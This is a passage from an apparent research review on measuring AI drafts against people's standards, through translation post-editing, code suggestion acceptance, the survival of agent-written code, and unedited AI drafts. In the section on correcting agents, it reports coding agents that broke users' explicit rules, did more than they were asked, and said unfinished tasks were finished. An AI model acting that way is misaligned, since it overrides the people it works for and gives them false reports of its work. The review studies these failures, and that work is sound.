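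These figures are averages across people, and individuals were harder to predict. The correlation between each translator's ratings and the TER of their own edits ranged from 0.326 to 0.552. On one segment that the raters expected to need heavy editing, one translator spent 43 seconds and changed nothing, while another spent 32 seconds and had a TER of 47%. Judging by edits alone, the first translator would seem to have needed no effort.

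Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, used more data and a newer translation system. Ten professional translators each corrected machine translations of 100 news sentences and translated another 100 from scratch. For the corrected sentences, HTER correlated at 0.70 with keystrokes, 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses of a second or more. It had almost no correlation with average pause length or with the wait before the translator's first action.

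HTER thus tracks physical work best, as expected of a count of changes, but even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variation in keystrokes unexplained. The result for the initial wait is more useful for judging fit. Translators waited about 37 seconds on average before doing anything, and the length of the wait was unrelated to how much they then changed. A good draft apparently reduces typing but does little to shorten the initial reading.

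The logs also recorded habits that had little to do with the drafts. When one translator corrected machine output, 63% of their keystrokes were deletions, against an average of 26%. The same person's share was 51% even when translating from scratch, so the high figure is weak evidence that the drafts were poor.

Ahsan and colleagues excluded one of the ten translators, who had left 68% of the machine's sentences untouched, nearly three times the next highest share. This is defensible in a study of typical effort, but that translator's log would be the first to examine for someone asking whether the drafts met the translator's standards. The time spent on each untouched sentence could at least help to show whether the translator read and approved it or clicked straight through.

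### The cost of deciding

*Time Is Effort* measures editing time in grammar correction, which involves only one language. Eight professional editors corrected three versions of each of 5,789 English sentences: the original and the output of two automatic grammar tools. Each version of a sentence went to a different editor. The originals took an average of 31.16 seconds, and the tools' versions took 26.82 and 27.46.

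Two strong tools saved only about four seconds per sentence. This may be partly because editors correcting a tool's output also saw the original sentence, so they had more to read. But editors probably spent much of their time reading each sentence and deciding whether anything was wrong with it.

The researchers estimated this with a regression, which calculates how much each feature of a sentence adds to the editing time when the other features stay the same. Rewriting added the most, followed by changes to punctuation. A sentence that needed no correction took 3.31 seconds less than expected from its other features, and the researchers interpreted this difference as the time needed to determine that a sentence is incorrect. That interpretation is indirect, because an editor also has to decide whether a correct sentence needs changes. Timing the sentences that editors left alone would be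 a more direct test, since nearly all the effort there is reading and deciding.

The edits only partly explained the editing time. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, and even the most accurate version was off by about 16 seconds on average. The model used the edits and the sentence length, but no information about the editor. Some of the error must come from differences in editors' speed, and some from the difficulty of the decision, which a list of edits doesn't record.

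### The same draft in a different interface

Effort also depends on the editing software. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) kept the drafts the same and varied the interface. Eight professional translators used four interfaces to correct machine translations from English into Dutch. One was plain, and two highlighted possible errors, each using a different automatic detection method. The last added suggested corrections that translators could accept with a click.

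Editing time, keystrokes and final quality did not differ significantly between the four conditions. With only eight translators, the study could easily have missed a modest average effect, especially since individuals reacted so differently. One type of highlight slowed one translator considerably and made another much faster. An earlier experiment, QE4PE, also found little or no gain in speed from highlights.

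The interface did affect which errors the translators fixed. The researchers had planted two critical errors in each text, such as a reversed negation or a serious omission. Translators fixed 62.5% of them in the plain interface, 90.6% with either kind of highlight, and 84.4% with highlights and suggestions. Each figure is based on only 32 chances to catch an error, but a gap of more than 20 points is probably not due to chance alone. The highlights were better than a real system's would have been, because the researchers manually highlighted any planted errors that the automatic methods had missed.

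This matters when effort is used to measure fit. The drafts had the same faults in every condition, and the translators presumably had the same standards, yet with the plain interface they left more than a third of the worst errors uncorrected, despite roughly the same total effort. If the surveyor's software started to highlight missing information, she might begin adding the line about the insurer, and her edit count would rise although the agent's drafts were no worse.

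Suggestions can distort the record too, because accepting one replaces a phrase with a single click, which takes fewer keystrokes than typing the same edit. They may also lead a person to accept wording they would not have chosen. The translators accepted 49% of suggestions on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%, and seven of the eight said the suggestions had influenced their choices.

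People's impressions aren't enough to establish whether they worked faster. Six of the eight thought the suggestions had made them faster, though the logs showed no average gain. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, four of the 18 translators felt slower when correcting machine output than when translating from scratch, although the logs showed that all 18 worked faster.

Signalling a segment's expected difficulty seems to influence editors less than marking a specific error. Moorkens and colleagues gave 33 translation students the same 80 segments and showed half of the segments with a red, amber or green light based on the earlier ratings. The lights made no significant difference to editing time or the amount of editing.

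### Reading one person's log

A revision log can show alternatives a person tried and rejected. In the slow session, the surveyor typed "believe", removed it, went back to "can confirm" and finally chose "think". The final version shows only that she changed the phrase. Judging by the log, she cares how certain she sounds, and "believe" didn't satisfy her either. A log can also show some departures that she noticed but left alone, such as a phrase she deleted and then restored.

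If the editor considers a change without making it, the log records only a gap between two events, not what she was looking at. Eye tracking could help identify that, but few offices will want to install it.

Long pauses are also a poor guide to how much something matters to her. They are better evidence of how hard a decision was. She always deletes prices from first letters, so she may do it in two seconds, while a choice between two acceptable words could take her a minute. A quick, consistent edit may well reflect a firmer rule than a slow one.

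There are also several reasons why a log might show more time or more pauses when the fit is no worse:

- **Length.** Ahsan and colleagues found that longer sentences raised every measure they modelled, including the wait before the first action. Length also affects how hard people expect the work to be. Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, looked at 37 sentences that translators had judged to need heavy editing but that turned out to need little. They were about twice as long as sentences with a similar amount of editing and good ratings. Koponen suggests that sheer length makes it harder to see what to change. Dividing by the number of words helps, but only fully if effort grows in proportion to length.
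- **Difficulty.** A letter with six dates and three measurements takes longer to check than a short note of thanks, even if the agent got everything right.
- **Interruptions.** A 25-second pause may be careful thought or a phone call. The grammar study dropped 334 of its 17,367 corrections because they took over 250 seconds. A cut-off like this removes most coffee breaks, but it can also remove the hardest decisions. van Tellingen and colleagues asked translators to write down the start and finish of any break during a text, which is more accurate but unrealistic in an ordinary office.
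- **Typing speed.** If the surveyor left 350 milliseconds between letters instead of 200, every gap in the word "think" would count as a pause. The quick session would then have seven pauses, or 0.32 per word, which is more than the slow session had at her normal speed.

Measured editing time also depends on what the software counts. Moorkens and colleagues timed each segment from the end of the previous one, so their times included reading and hesitation. The interface in the highlights study timed a sentence only while it was active, and missed any reading or searching the translator did elsewhere. The researchers therefore based their main comparison on the time between opening and saving each text. If the surveyor's software also timed only the active sentence, it might leave out the two minutes she spent with her diary.

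An editor's seconds per word on a new letter are more informative when compared with her own usual figure for similar letters than with a colleague's, because her typing speed and habits stay roughly the same. The comparison still can't show whether a slow edit came from a draft that fit her standards badly or one that was hard to check. To distinguish the two, she would have to say what she was doing during the pauses.

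## Acceptance, correction and survival of AI-written code

Programmers leave a fuller record of what they do with AI output than most office workers. Code editors log which suggestions a programmer accepts, some tools save the whole conversation with an agent, and version control software keeps every committed change to a project. Researchers have used all of these records to build measures of AI-written code. The measures are taken at different stages, and the later the stage, the more people have influenced what happened to the code.

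Suppose the surveyor's firm employs a programmer who is writing a tool to book site visits, and he uses AI for most of it.

### Accepting a suggestion

Assistants such as GitHub Copilot began with inline suggestions. While the programmer types, the editor shows a possible continuation in grey. He can press Tab to insert it or dismiss it by typing on. The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that he accepts.

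A programmer who accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab can still change or delete any of it. Suppose the editor suggests eight lines that check whether two visits overlap, and he wants only the first three. He presses Tab, deletes the other five and renames a variable, and the log records an acceptance. He already knows what he wants for the next line, so he types it without reading the suggestion, which happens to be identical, and the log records a rejection. An acceptance therefore means only that the suggestion looked more useful than an empty line, and a rejection may have nothing to do with the suggested code.

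Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, compared Copilot usage logs with a survey of programmers. Acceptance rates tracked programmers' sense of their own productivity better than measures of how long the accepted code lasted did. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers label what they were doing in recordings of their own Copilot sessions. Checking suggestions took time, and programmers sometimes accepted code first and checked it later.

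*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which programmers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions. Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected AI code suggestions on more than 50 features of the developer, the project and the moment of the suggestion. Their data covered 66,329 suggestions (66,239 by another count in the same paper) made to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months.

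Acceptance varied mostly with the developer and the project. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the previous week, had longer gaps between suggestions, or were working on a project where acceptance was already common. Of the features describing the moment of the suggestion, only the version of the code editor made a difference, with more acceptances on older versions. The company explained this by saying that its model had fallen behind the newer software libraries that developers were using.

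The groups did not differ significantly in the suggestion's length, its similarity to the preceding code, or the developer's habit of editing accepted code. A developer who readily accepts suggestions may edit them a lot afterwards or hardly at all, so the acceptance rate is a poor substitute for an edit count.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features, none of which described the suggestion itself. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it predicted the developer's decision correctly 92.2% of the time. A large language model asked to make the same prediction was right only about half the time. A developer's past acceptance rate was among the most useful predictors, but a high rate may mean either that the tool suits that developer's standards or that the developer accepts whatever appears and fixes it later.

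The acceptance rate also depends on when suggestions appear. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that used typing speed, pauses, undos and similar behaviour, but not the code itself, to withhold suggestions when the developer seemed unlikely to want one. After they installed it, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and requests to the language model fell by about 35%.

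The filter can't account for all of that rise. Even if developers would have refused every suggestion it withheld, removing 35% of the total would lift the acceptance rate only from 18.4% to about 28%. The rest must come from other differences between the two periods, such as the tasks or the developers' familiarity with the tool. Only nine people used the tool regularly, so chance could also play a part. The result still shows that a filter can easily raise the acceptance rate without improving any suggestions.

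Researchers also choose what counts as a rejection. Al Awad and colleagues recorded one when the developer asked for another suggestion or did nothing for 30 seconds. If the booking programmer took a phone call for that long, this rule would count the suggestion on his screen as rejected.

An acceptance rate does reflect one person's judgment, but he makes that judgment quickly, usually before he has run the code, and he is deciding whether the text is worth having in front of him. He may not hold the code to his full standard until much later.

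### Following an agent's lines into a commit

An agent takes on larger pieces of work. The programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands before the programmer looks at the result. When he is satisfied, he makes a *commit*, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. The commit is the nearest equivalent to the surveyor sending her letter.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected agent sessions from public projects whose developers had installed a logging tool called Entire. The tool links each session to the commits that came out of it. To trace the agent's lines, the researchers start with each file as it stood before the agent touched it. They replay the agent's edits in order, comparing the file before and after each edit, and tag every new line as the agent's. They then check which of the tagged lines are in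 the committed file. This gives two rates:

- coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced
- survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

Suppose the agent writes 100 lines for the booking tool, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has produced 120 lines, and 100 remain. The programmer deletes 30, rewrites 10 and commits the other 60. Coding efficiency is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the survival rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. Coding efficiency is lower because its denominator also includes the 20 lines the agent itself replaced.

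Both rates count a line as either kept or lost. If the programmer changes one variable name in a line, it counts as lost, just as if he had rewritten the whole line. A line that he moves to another file also counts as deleted. Moved lines seem to be a small problem, because when the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, the code had not reappeared in any form in 92.

In the data up to September 2026, coding efficiency was 59.4%, so about three fifths of the lines that agents produced reached a commit. Other papers give a much lower figure for the same project. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite it for the finding that only 44% of agent-written code survives into commits. That was the coding efficiency in the first release of the data, in April 2026. The summary published with that release used the word "survives" for it, although the survival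 rate as the researchers define it was higher:

| April 2026 data | Coding efficiency | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions with agent code in the commit | 44.3% | 50.3% |
| Collaborative coding | 38.2% | 44.1% |
| Vibe coding | 59.0% | 64.6% |

"Vibe coding" here means that the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and "collaborative" means that it wrote a smaller share. The April summary also includes a different 44%, the share of turns in which users interrupted or pushed back against the agent.

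The 44.3% and the 59.4% therefore measure the same thing in different data. Between the two releases, the number of sessions more than tripled, the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. It had the higher efficiency in April, so its growth would have raised the average, but it can't explain the whole increase. April's rate for vibe coding was 59.0%, so the average would have stayed below 59.4% even if every session had been vibe coding. Efficiency must have risen within at least one mode. The agents may have improved, the new projects may have been easier, or programmers may have become less strict.

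The same doubt applies to the gap between the modes. Baumann and colleagues note that vibe coders may keep more of the code because it suits them better or because they look at it less closely. Some of the gap also comes from the definition, which excludes heavy manual rewriting from the vibe coding figures. If a programmer rewrites 10 of the agent's 100 lines by hand, the agent no longer wrote 99% of the commit, and the session counts as collaborative.

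In the April data, programmers deleted 42.2% of the lines that agents produced, while agents or programmers rewrote only about 13%. Some of the deleted code may have been scratch work that nobody meant to keep, such as a script for testing an idea. Deleting that code would not show that it fell short of the programmer's standard.

The figures probably overstate the agents' performance, because a programmer who abandons a session never commits its log. They also cover only the sessions that the researchers could match clearly to a commit, 47.7% of the total in the September data. The developers were early users of a new tool who agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the tool.

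The code a programmer commits is better evidence of his standard than the suggestions he accepts with the Tab key, because he has had a chance to read and run it and he commits it under his own name. In a shared project, he may also consider what his colleagues will accept, so some of the lines he deletes may break their rules rather than his own.

### Telling the agent to redo it

Explaining what is wrong with code is often quicker than fixing it, whereas the surveyor can fix a word faster than she can explain the problem. Suppose the agent has written its own function for reading dates, although the booking tool already has one. The programmer tells the agent to use the existing function, the agent replaces 40 lines, and he commits the result unchanged. A researcher who compares the agent's last draft with the commit will find an edit distance of zero and a survival rate of 100%, the same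 as if the agent had got it right the first time.

Coding efficiency does reflect this kind of correction, because the 40 discarded lines stay in the denominator. Baumann and colleagues report that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user pushes back. The difference between the two rates therefore roughly indicates how much correction happens by instruction, though it also includes code the agent rewrote unprompted.

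Such corrections are common. In the September data, Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions are included, and the pushback rate was similar in every coding mode. A language model classified the prompts, and its pushback labels matched the researchers' own 79% of the time in a sample of 100. The model was also instructed to count a change of mind as a correction, such as when a user decides partway through to skip the tests. If the programmer asks for a weekly calendar and then decides he wants a monthly one, the weekly layout was still what he wanted when the agent wrote it.

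Sometimes users object before there is any code to edit. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent proposes an approach before starting work. The step that ends this mode made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it could carry it out. Counting edits would miss these cases, even though the user had rejected the whole approach.

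Tang and colleagues studied what users complain about. They combined the April SWE-chat data with chat logs from another tool, totaling 20,574 sessions in 1,639 projects. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer's messages showed that the agent had gone against what they asked for or meant. In a second pass, a model removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

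Faulty code appeared in only 17.8% of the episodes. More often the agent had broken an explicit rule (38.3%), misread what the developer wanted (27.0%) or misreported its own work, for example by saying that an unfinished task was finished (22.6%). An episode could fall into more than one category. Many of the broken rules concerned how the agent should work, such as not asking for confirmation or reusing an existing to-do list. A user can have strong standards for how the agent works, but violating them may change the code little or not at all.

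The researchers could see how an episode was resolved in only 9.3% of cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself.

The ratio of about 17 instructions to every manual fix is not a reliable measure of how often developers do each, because the study found episodes by looking for pushback and counted a takeover only if the developer mentioned it in the chat. If the booking programmer fixed a wrong date format in his editor without saying so, the study would miss it. Tang and colleagues say that small coding errors are especially likely to be missed this way. Chat logs are therefore better for finding broken rules and misunderstandings, while edit records are better for finding small faults that take less time to fix than to describe.

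Whether a developer takes over from an agent or tells it what to fix seems to depend partly on which takes less effort. Developers took over most often, in 13.3% of visible resolutions, when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse. Developers also took over more often when the agent was in a code editor (7.3% of visible resolutions) than when they used one from the command line (3.0%). A programmer who switched between the two might therefore seem to have become more or less demanding when he had only changed how he made corrections.

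Each of these complaints comes from one programmer and often includes the reason for the correction, which an edit almost never does. But by design, the study covered only what developers instructed and intended, not their preferences and values, because chat logs can't reliably show them. A dislike the programmer never mentions, like the surveyor's dislike of "please do not hesitate", would not appear.

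### What happens after the merge

In a shared project, the programmer usually opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add his commits to the main version, and a reviewer may ask for changes before merging it. After the merge, anyone on the project can alter or delete the lines. Several studies have treated the time until that happens as a sign of quality and used it to compare code from agents with code from people. SWE-chat, by contrast, measures survival only up to the commit.

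The studies disagree about whether agent code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or less. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure survival. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 public projects, and followed each line until someone changed it or until the end of 2025, at least five months later. They then repeated the analysis with 88 defensible combinations of methodological choices.

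They compared two groups of AI-written code with human code from the same projects. One group, which they call human-supervised, came from Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The other came from Devin, an agent that its maker describes as an autonomous software engineer. They report each comparison as a *hazard ratio*. If 10 in every 10,000 human-written lines that are still unchanged get changed on a given day, a ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in every 10,000 such agent-written lines do. A ratio below 1 therefore means that agent code lasts longer than human code.

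Some studies track a line of code by its number in the file. If someone adds a comment at the top, every line below moves down, and the tracking program reports changes that never happened. Other studies follow the line itself, even when it moves or the file is renamed. When researchers checked about 300 lines by hand, tracking by line number was right in 35.9% of the cases where it reported a change, compared with 98.7% for following the line itself. They also ran both methods on 276,314 lines. Devin's ratio was 0.99 with line numbers and 1.29 with the more accurate method, while the supervised agents' ratio changed less, from 0.77 to 0.67.

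Devin's ratio depended on the unit of counting. It was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block of neighbouring lines did. The main reason for the difference is a single pull request that added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's code in the study. People later changed only 4.8% of those lines. Without that pull request, the ratio per line rises to 1.42. The supervised agents' ratios were 0.89, 0.72 and 0.83, all below 1.

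Projects often contain files that a program generated or someone copied in from elsewhere, and counting them changes the results. People changed 46.5% of the human lines when these files were included and 25.0% when they were excluded. Most of the difference came from one bundled file. Including them also made both groups of agents look far better than people, with ratios below 0.4.

**Error estimates.** When someone reorganises a file, 500 lines may change at once. Treating them as 500 independent pieces of evidence makes the confidence interval far too narrow. For Devin's ratio of 0.90 per line, this method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which suggests a clear difference from human code. Accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's code could last for a much longer or much shorter time than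 human code.

This last choice did the most to decide the verdict on Devin. The table shows how many of the 88 analyses found that agent code lasted longer, found no significant difference, or found that people changed it sooner:

| Agent code | Compared with human code in | Lines treated as independent | Lines grouped by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | all projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
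| Supervised agents | the same project | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | all projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | the same project | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

An analysis that treats lines of code as independent can produce almost any verdict on Devin, but nearly all the differences disappear when lines are grouped by project. The researchers also shuffled the labels for agent and human code at random 500 times, and the shuffled data often gave as many "sooner" verdicts for Devin as the real data did. This doesn't prove that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both kinds, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more.

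For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but hardly ever its direction. Of their 44 ratios, 42 were below 1, and shuffled labels rarely produced so many "longer" results. Most of this is due to Copilot, the only one of the four whose code lasted significantly longer than human code in the same projects (ratio 0.65).

When a line of AI-written code stays unchanged, that is weak evidence that it met anyone's standards. People may leave it alone because it is good, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because they are afraid to change it. A changed line is ambiguous too, since a firm might rewrite good calendar code in its booking tool because it has opened a second office.

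It is also unclear whose standards a change reflects. The study covered only merged pull requests, so someone had already accepted every line. After the merge, human developers made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent code, but the study doesn't show how often they were the people who had requested that code. Results also varied widely between projects. In one, people later changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human-written lines. In another, they changed 73% and 1%, though the 73% is based on only 30 lines. A survival rate mostly reflects a project and its needs over time, and only in small part an individual programmer's standard.

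When Devin changed its own merged code, the median delay was 2.8 days, and 14 of the 20 such commits that the researchers examined belonged to the original piece of work. Some of these may have been delayed corrections, where a person merged the code, found it inadequate and told Devin to fix it. For Copilot the median was 42 days, and most of the commits examined were ordinary later maintenance.

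### Inferring why someone changed the code

If researchers knew why each line changed, they could count the corrections and exclude new features. They usually infer the reason by searching each commit's message for keywords. A message that starts with "fix:" counts as a repair, and one that starts with "feat:" as a new feature. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models on the 5,303 commits that had first changed the lines in their study. The models received each commit's message, file list and changes, and assigned it one of four purposes: fixing a defect, improving existing code, adding or adapting functions, or preventing future problems.

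One of the researchers labelled 618 of the commits by hand. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Keyword rules scored 0.38 against the human labels. The language models, alone or combined, scored 0.69 to 0.72. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits scored 0.68 against each other, so the models did about as well as a second person would have.

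The models did almost as well without the code, scoring 0.68 to 0.74 with only the commit message. Their advantage over the keyword rules apparently came from using the meaning of the whole message.

The conclusion about Devin again depended on the method. The keyword rules showed that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than they changed human code, but none of the language models showed such a difference, and neither did the human labels. After allowing for the models' mistakes, about one in four of the commits that changed code after a merge fixed a defect, whether the code came from Devin, the supervised agents or people.

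Keyword rules can produce errors that are easy to miss. In the same group's earlier study, one version of the rules matched parts of words, so "auth", a security term, also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commit messages. As a result, people appeared to change agent code to prevent future problems much more often than they changed human code.

When all three language models gave the same answer, it matched the human label 86% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority answer matched only 54% of the time. Rahman and colleagues recommend that people label the commits with split answers themselves.

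Even a correct label may not show whose standard prompted an edit. In a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", someone changed 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules classified the commit as a defect repair, while two of the three models classified it as an improvement. Most of the edits changed only names, values or formatting so that the code would pass the project's automatic style check. The programmer who accepted Devin's version may have been happy with its style.

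## Why people leave unsatisfactory output unedited

A programmer who commits an agent's code unchanged may be happy with it, or may have left in something that doesn't meet their standards. *Silent acceptance* means leaving such a departure unedited without comment. The surveyor did this twice in her letter to Mr Hale. She didn't notice one departure and didn't think the other was worth fixing.

People may also leave a draft unedited because it has changed their minds, or because they are tired or in a hurry. Someone might read in a draft letter that the drains caused a crack in a house and agree, although on her own she would have blamed the oak tree beside it. She might also send a letter at six in the evening that she would have corrected at ten in the morning.

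When people leave unsatisfactory output unedited, the edit count is too low whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. Highlighting a faulty phrase helps someone who missed it, but not someone who saw it and left it.

### When an edit is worth making

A simple rule from economics explains much of why people leave unsatisfactory output unedited. They make an edit only when its expected benefit outweighs what they give up to make it, which is mostly time. The expected benefit is the chance that the edit fixes something, multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

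Suppose that looking up a visit in her diary takes the surveyor two minutes, and that a wrong date would cost her an hour of phone calls and a second letter. Finding a better closing sentence takes her 30 seconds. The table puts everything in minutes of her ordinary working time, with invented figures:

| What she could do | Chance it fixes something | Loss prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Does she do it? |
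|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the date | 5% | 60 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Check the date after a long run of correct ones | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| Check the date near a deadline, when each minute counts double | 5% | 60 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Replace the closing formula in a routine letter | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | No |
| Replace it in a letter to her biggest client | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Her standard is the same in every row.

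The rows about the date concern whether she checks it. She can't correct an error she hasn't found, so failing to notice one is partly a decision too. Not checking can be sensible, because if only 2% of the dates are wrong, checking them all wastes her time. But it makes her edits a less accurate record of the agent's errors. When 5% of the dates were wrong and she checked each one, she corrected a date in 5% of her letters. Now 2% are wrong and she corrects none, so the agent has improved, but her edits make the improvement look larger than it is.

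The rule also means that a worse draft can get fewer edits. Suppose a draft has eight small departures from her standards, and she would spend at most 15 seconds fixing each one, but each takes 30. She leaves all eight alone, yet she makes one edit to a draft whose only fault is the price.

How much a person edits also depends on whether she expects the agent to remember her corrections. Suppose leaving the closing formula in a letter annoys her as much as losing 15 seconds. If she believes the agent forgets every correction, deleting the formula spares her that annoyance once. If she believes it remembers and she sends 200 letters a year, the same edit spares her the equivalent of 50 minutes. She should therefore edit more when she expects the agent to remember, even though the drafts are no worse.

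People estimate whether a change is worth the effort rather than calculating it, and their estimates can be badly wrong. Someone who overrates the agent will skip checks that were worth making.

### Departures that nobody notices

The best evidence that people miss serious faults comes from a 2025 simulation in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of them containing planted errors. Most of the physicians missed serious mistakes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The PcMED Project's figure of two thirds probably comes from the same study.

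Because the researchers planted the errors, they know exactly where the drafts fall short. They can therefore recognise silent acceptance without asking anyone, which most studies of editing cannot do. But no real patient was waiting for the reply, and a physician might read more carefully if one were.

The result also concerns errors that any doctor would want to fix, so people may miss departures from their personal standards at a different rate. How easily the surveyor notices a departure has little to do with how much it matters. She spots "I hope you are well" at once because it grates, but she may miss a wrong date because it looks just like a right one.

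In the real-clinic pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. They were evidently not sending whatever the software produced, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, someone can edit a message without checking all of it. A doctor might cut the opening line, soften one phrase and leave the wrong dose in place, and the edits would look like proof of a careful reading. Silent acceptance happens in edited drafts as well as untouched ones, and it is probably harder to detect in the edited ones.

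Coached editors and professional translators miss things too, as Snover and colleagues' second checking pass and van Tellingen and colleagues' planted errors showed.

### Editing a draft into one's own style

Departures from someone's personal style are harder to study than a wrong dose, because nobody can plant them without knowing the person well. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead compared people's edited drafts with the same people's unassisted writing.

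The researchers recruited 100 people online, analysed the work of 81, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Participants picked six of eight writing tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology letter, and made up some details for each. The researchers divided each person's tasks at random into two blocks. Participants wrote one block alone. For the other, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their details into short drafts, which they edited to reflect their personal style. They had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but didn't have to change anything.

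To measure style, the researchers used LUAR, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to texts by the same author, even when the subjects differ. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Of the style models they tried, LUAR was the best at matching unassisted texts to the participants who wrote them.

The table shows the main results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

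| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's unassisted writing, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to machine text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's unassisted writing, compared with its similarity to machine text | −1.43 |
| Edited text's similarity to other people's edited texts, compared with its similarity to the person's unassisted writing | 1.14 |
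| Participants' ratings of how well the text captured their style, edited compared with unassisted | 0.01 |

Editing made the drafts somewhat more like each participant's own writing and less like a machine's. The drafts moved more towards that participant's style than towards other participants' styles, so the edits did more than make the text sound generally human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another changed "assistance" to "help". Some removed flowery phrases, while others added clichés.

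The edited texts stayed much closer to machine writing than to the participants' own writing. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than anything their editors had written alone. People made individual edits, but the text they left in place was largely the same for everyone. This suggests that edits could help reveal a person's standards, but that unedited text is a poor source because most of its style comes from the model.

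Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated their edited texts as better matches for their style than the original drafts (*g* = 0.56), and as no less representative of it than what they had written alone. This last comparison was exploratory and not registered in advance. Overall, the ratings and the LUAR scores had a correlation of only 0.244.

Baumler and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Participants may have missed some patterns typical of AI writing, because people tend to look for a few well-known signs, such as em dashes or the word "delve", and may overlook subtler ones. They may also have accepted many differences by telling themselves that the draft was close enough to what they would have written.

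Alternatively, LUAR may measure features people don't care about. A statistical habit, such as how often someone uses "which", can help identify an author without mattering to that author. If participants would still accept the text after careful review, the remaining machine habits don't depart from their standards, and participants weren't silently accepting unsatisfactory output.

The study's results can't show which of these readings is correct, and a person's standard may differ from their unassisted writing in any case. Some of the edits that brought a text closer to its editor's own writing looked like typing errors. The surveyor makes typing errors too, but they aren't part of her standard. Similarity to a person's unassisted writing therefore measures their habits, including some they don't want.

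The design has other limits, most of which the researchers point out:

- They had only two unassisted texts to compare each participant's edited work with, and those came from different tasks. Someone may write an apology quite differently from wedding vows. The researchers think this may have made the edited texts look less like the participant's own style than they were.
- Even two texts that one person writes alone won't match perfectly, so the edited text could never have reached a similarity of 1.
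- The writing was pretend. Nobody was going to read the vows aloud or send the apology, so the expected benefit of another edit was close to nothing. People might have removed more of the machine's style from vows they were really going to say.
- Participants rated each text soon after writing or editing it. They may have been too close to it to judge, and a rating a week later would be nearer to a careful review.

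A more direct test of the two readings would be to show participants the traces of AI style left in their text and ask whether they wanted to remove them. Baumler and colleagues suggest building tools that point out such traces, but they warn that these tools could prescribe what it means to "sound like" oneself. Someone who had never thought about sentence rhythm might start to dislike the draft's rhythm once a tool had flagged it.

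For now, people seem content to edit AI drafts. Asked how they would like to handle such writing in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the draft as it was. Participants found writing alone somewhat more demanding and time-consuming than editing. Those who preferred to write alone were more bothered by the drafts' lack of originality than by the work of fixing their style. An edit count would hardly reflect that complaint, since a few changes of wording can't make a dull draft original.

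### When the draft shapes the judgment

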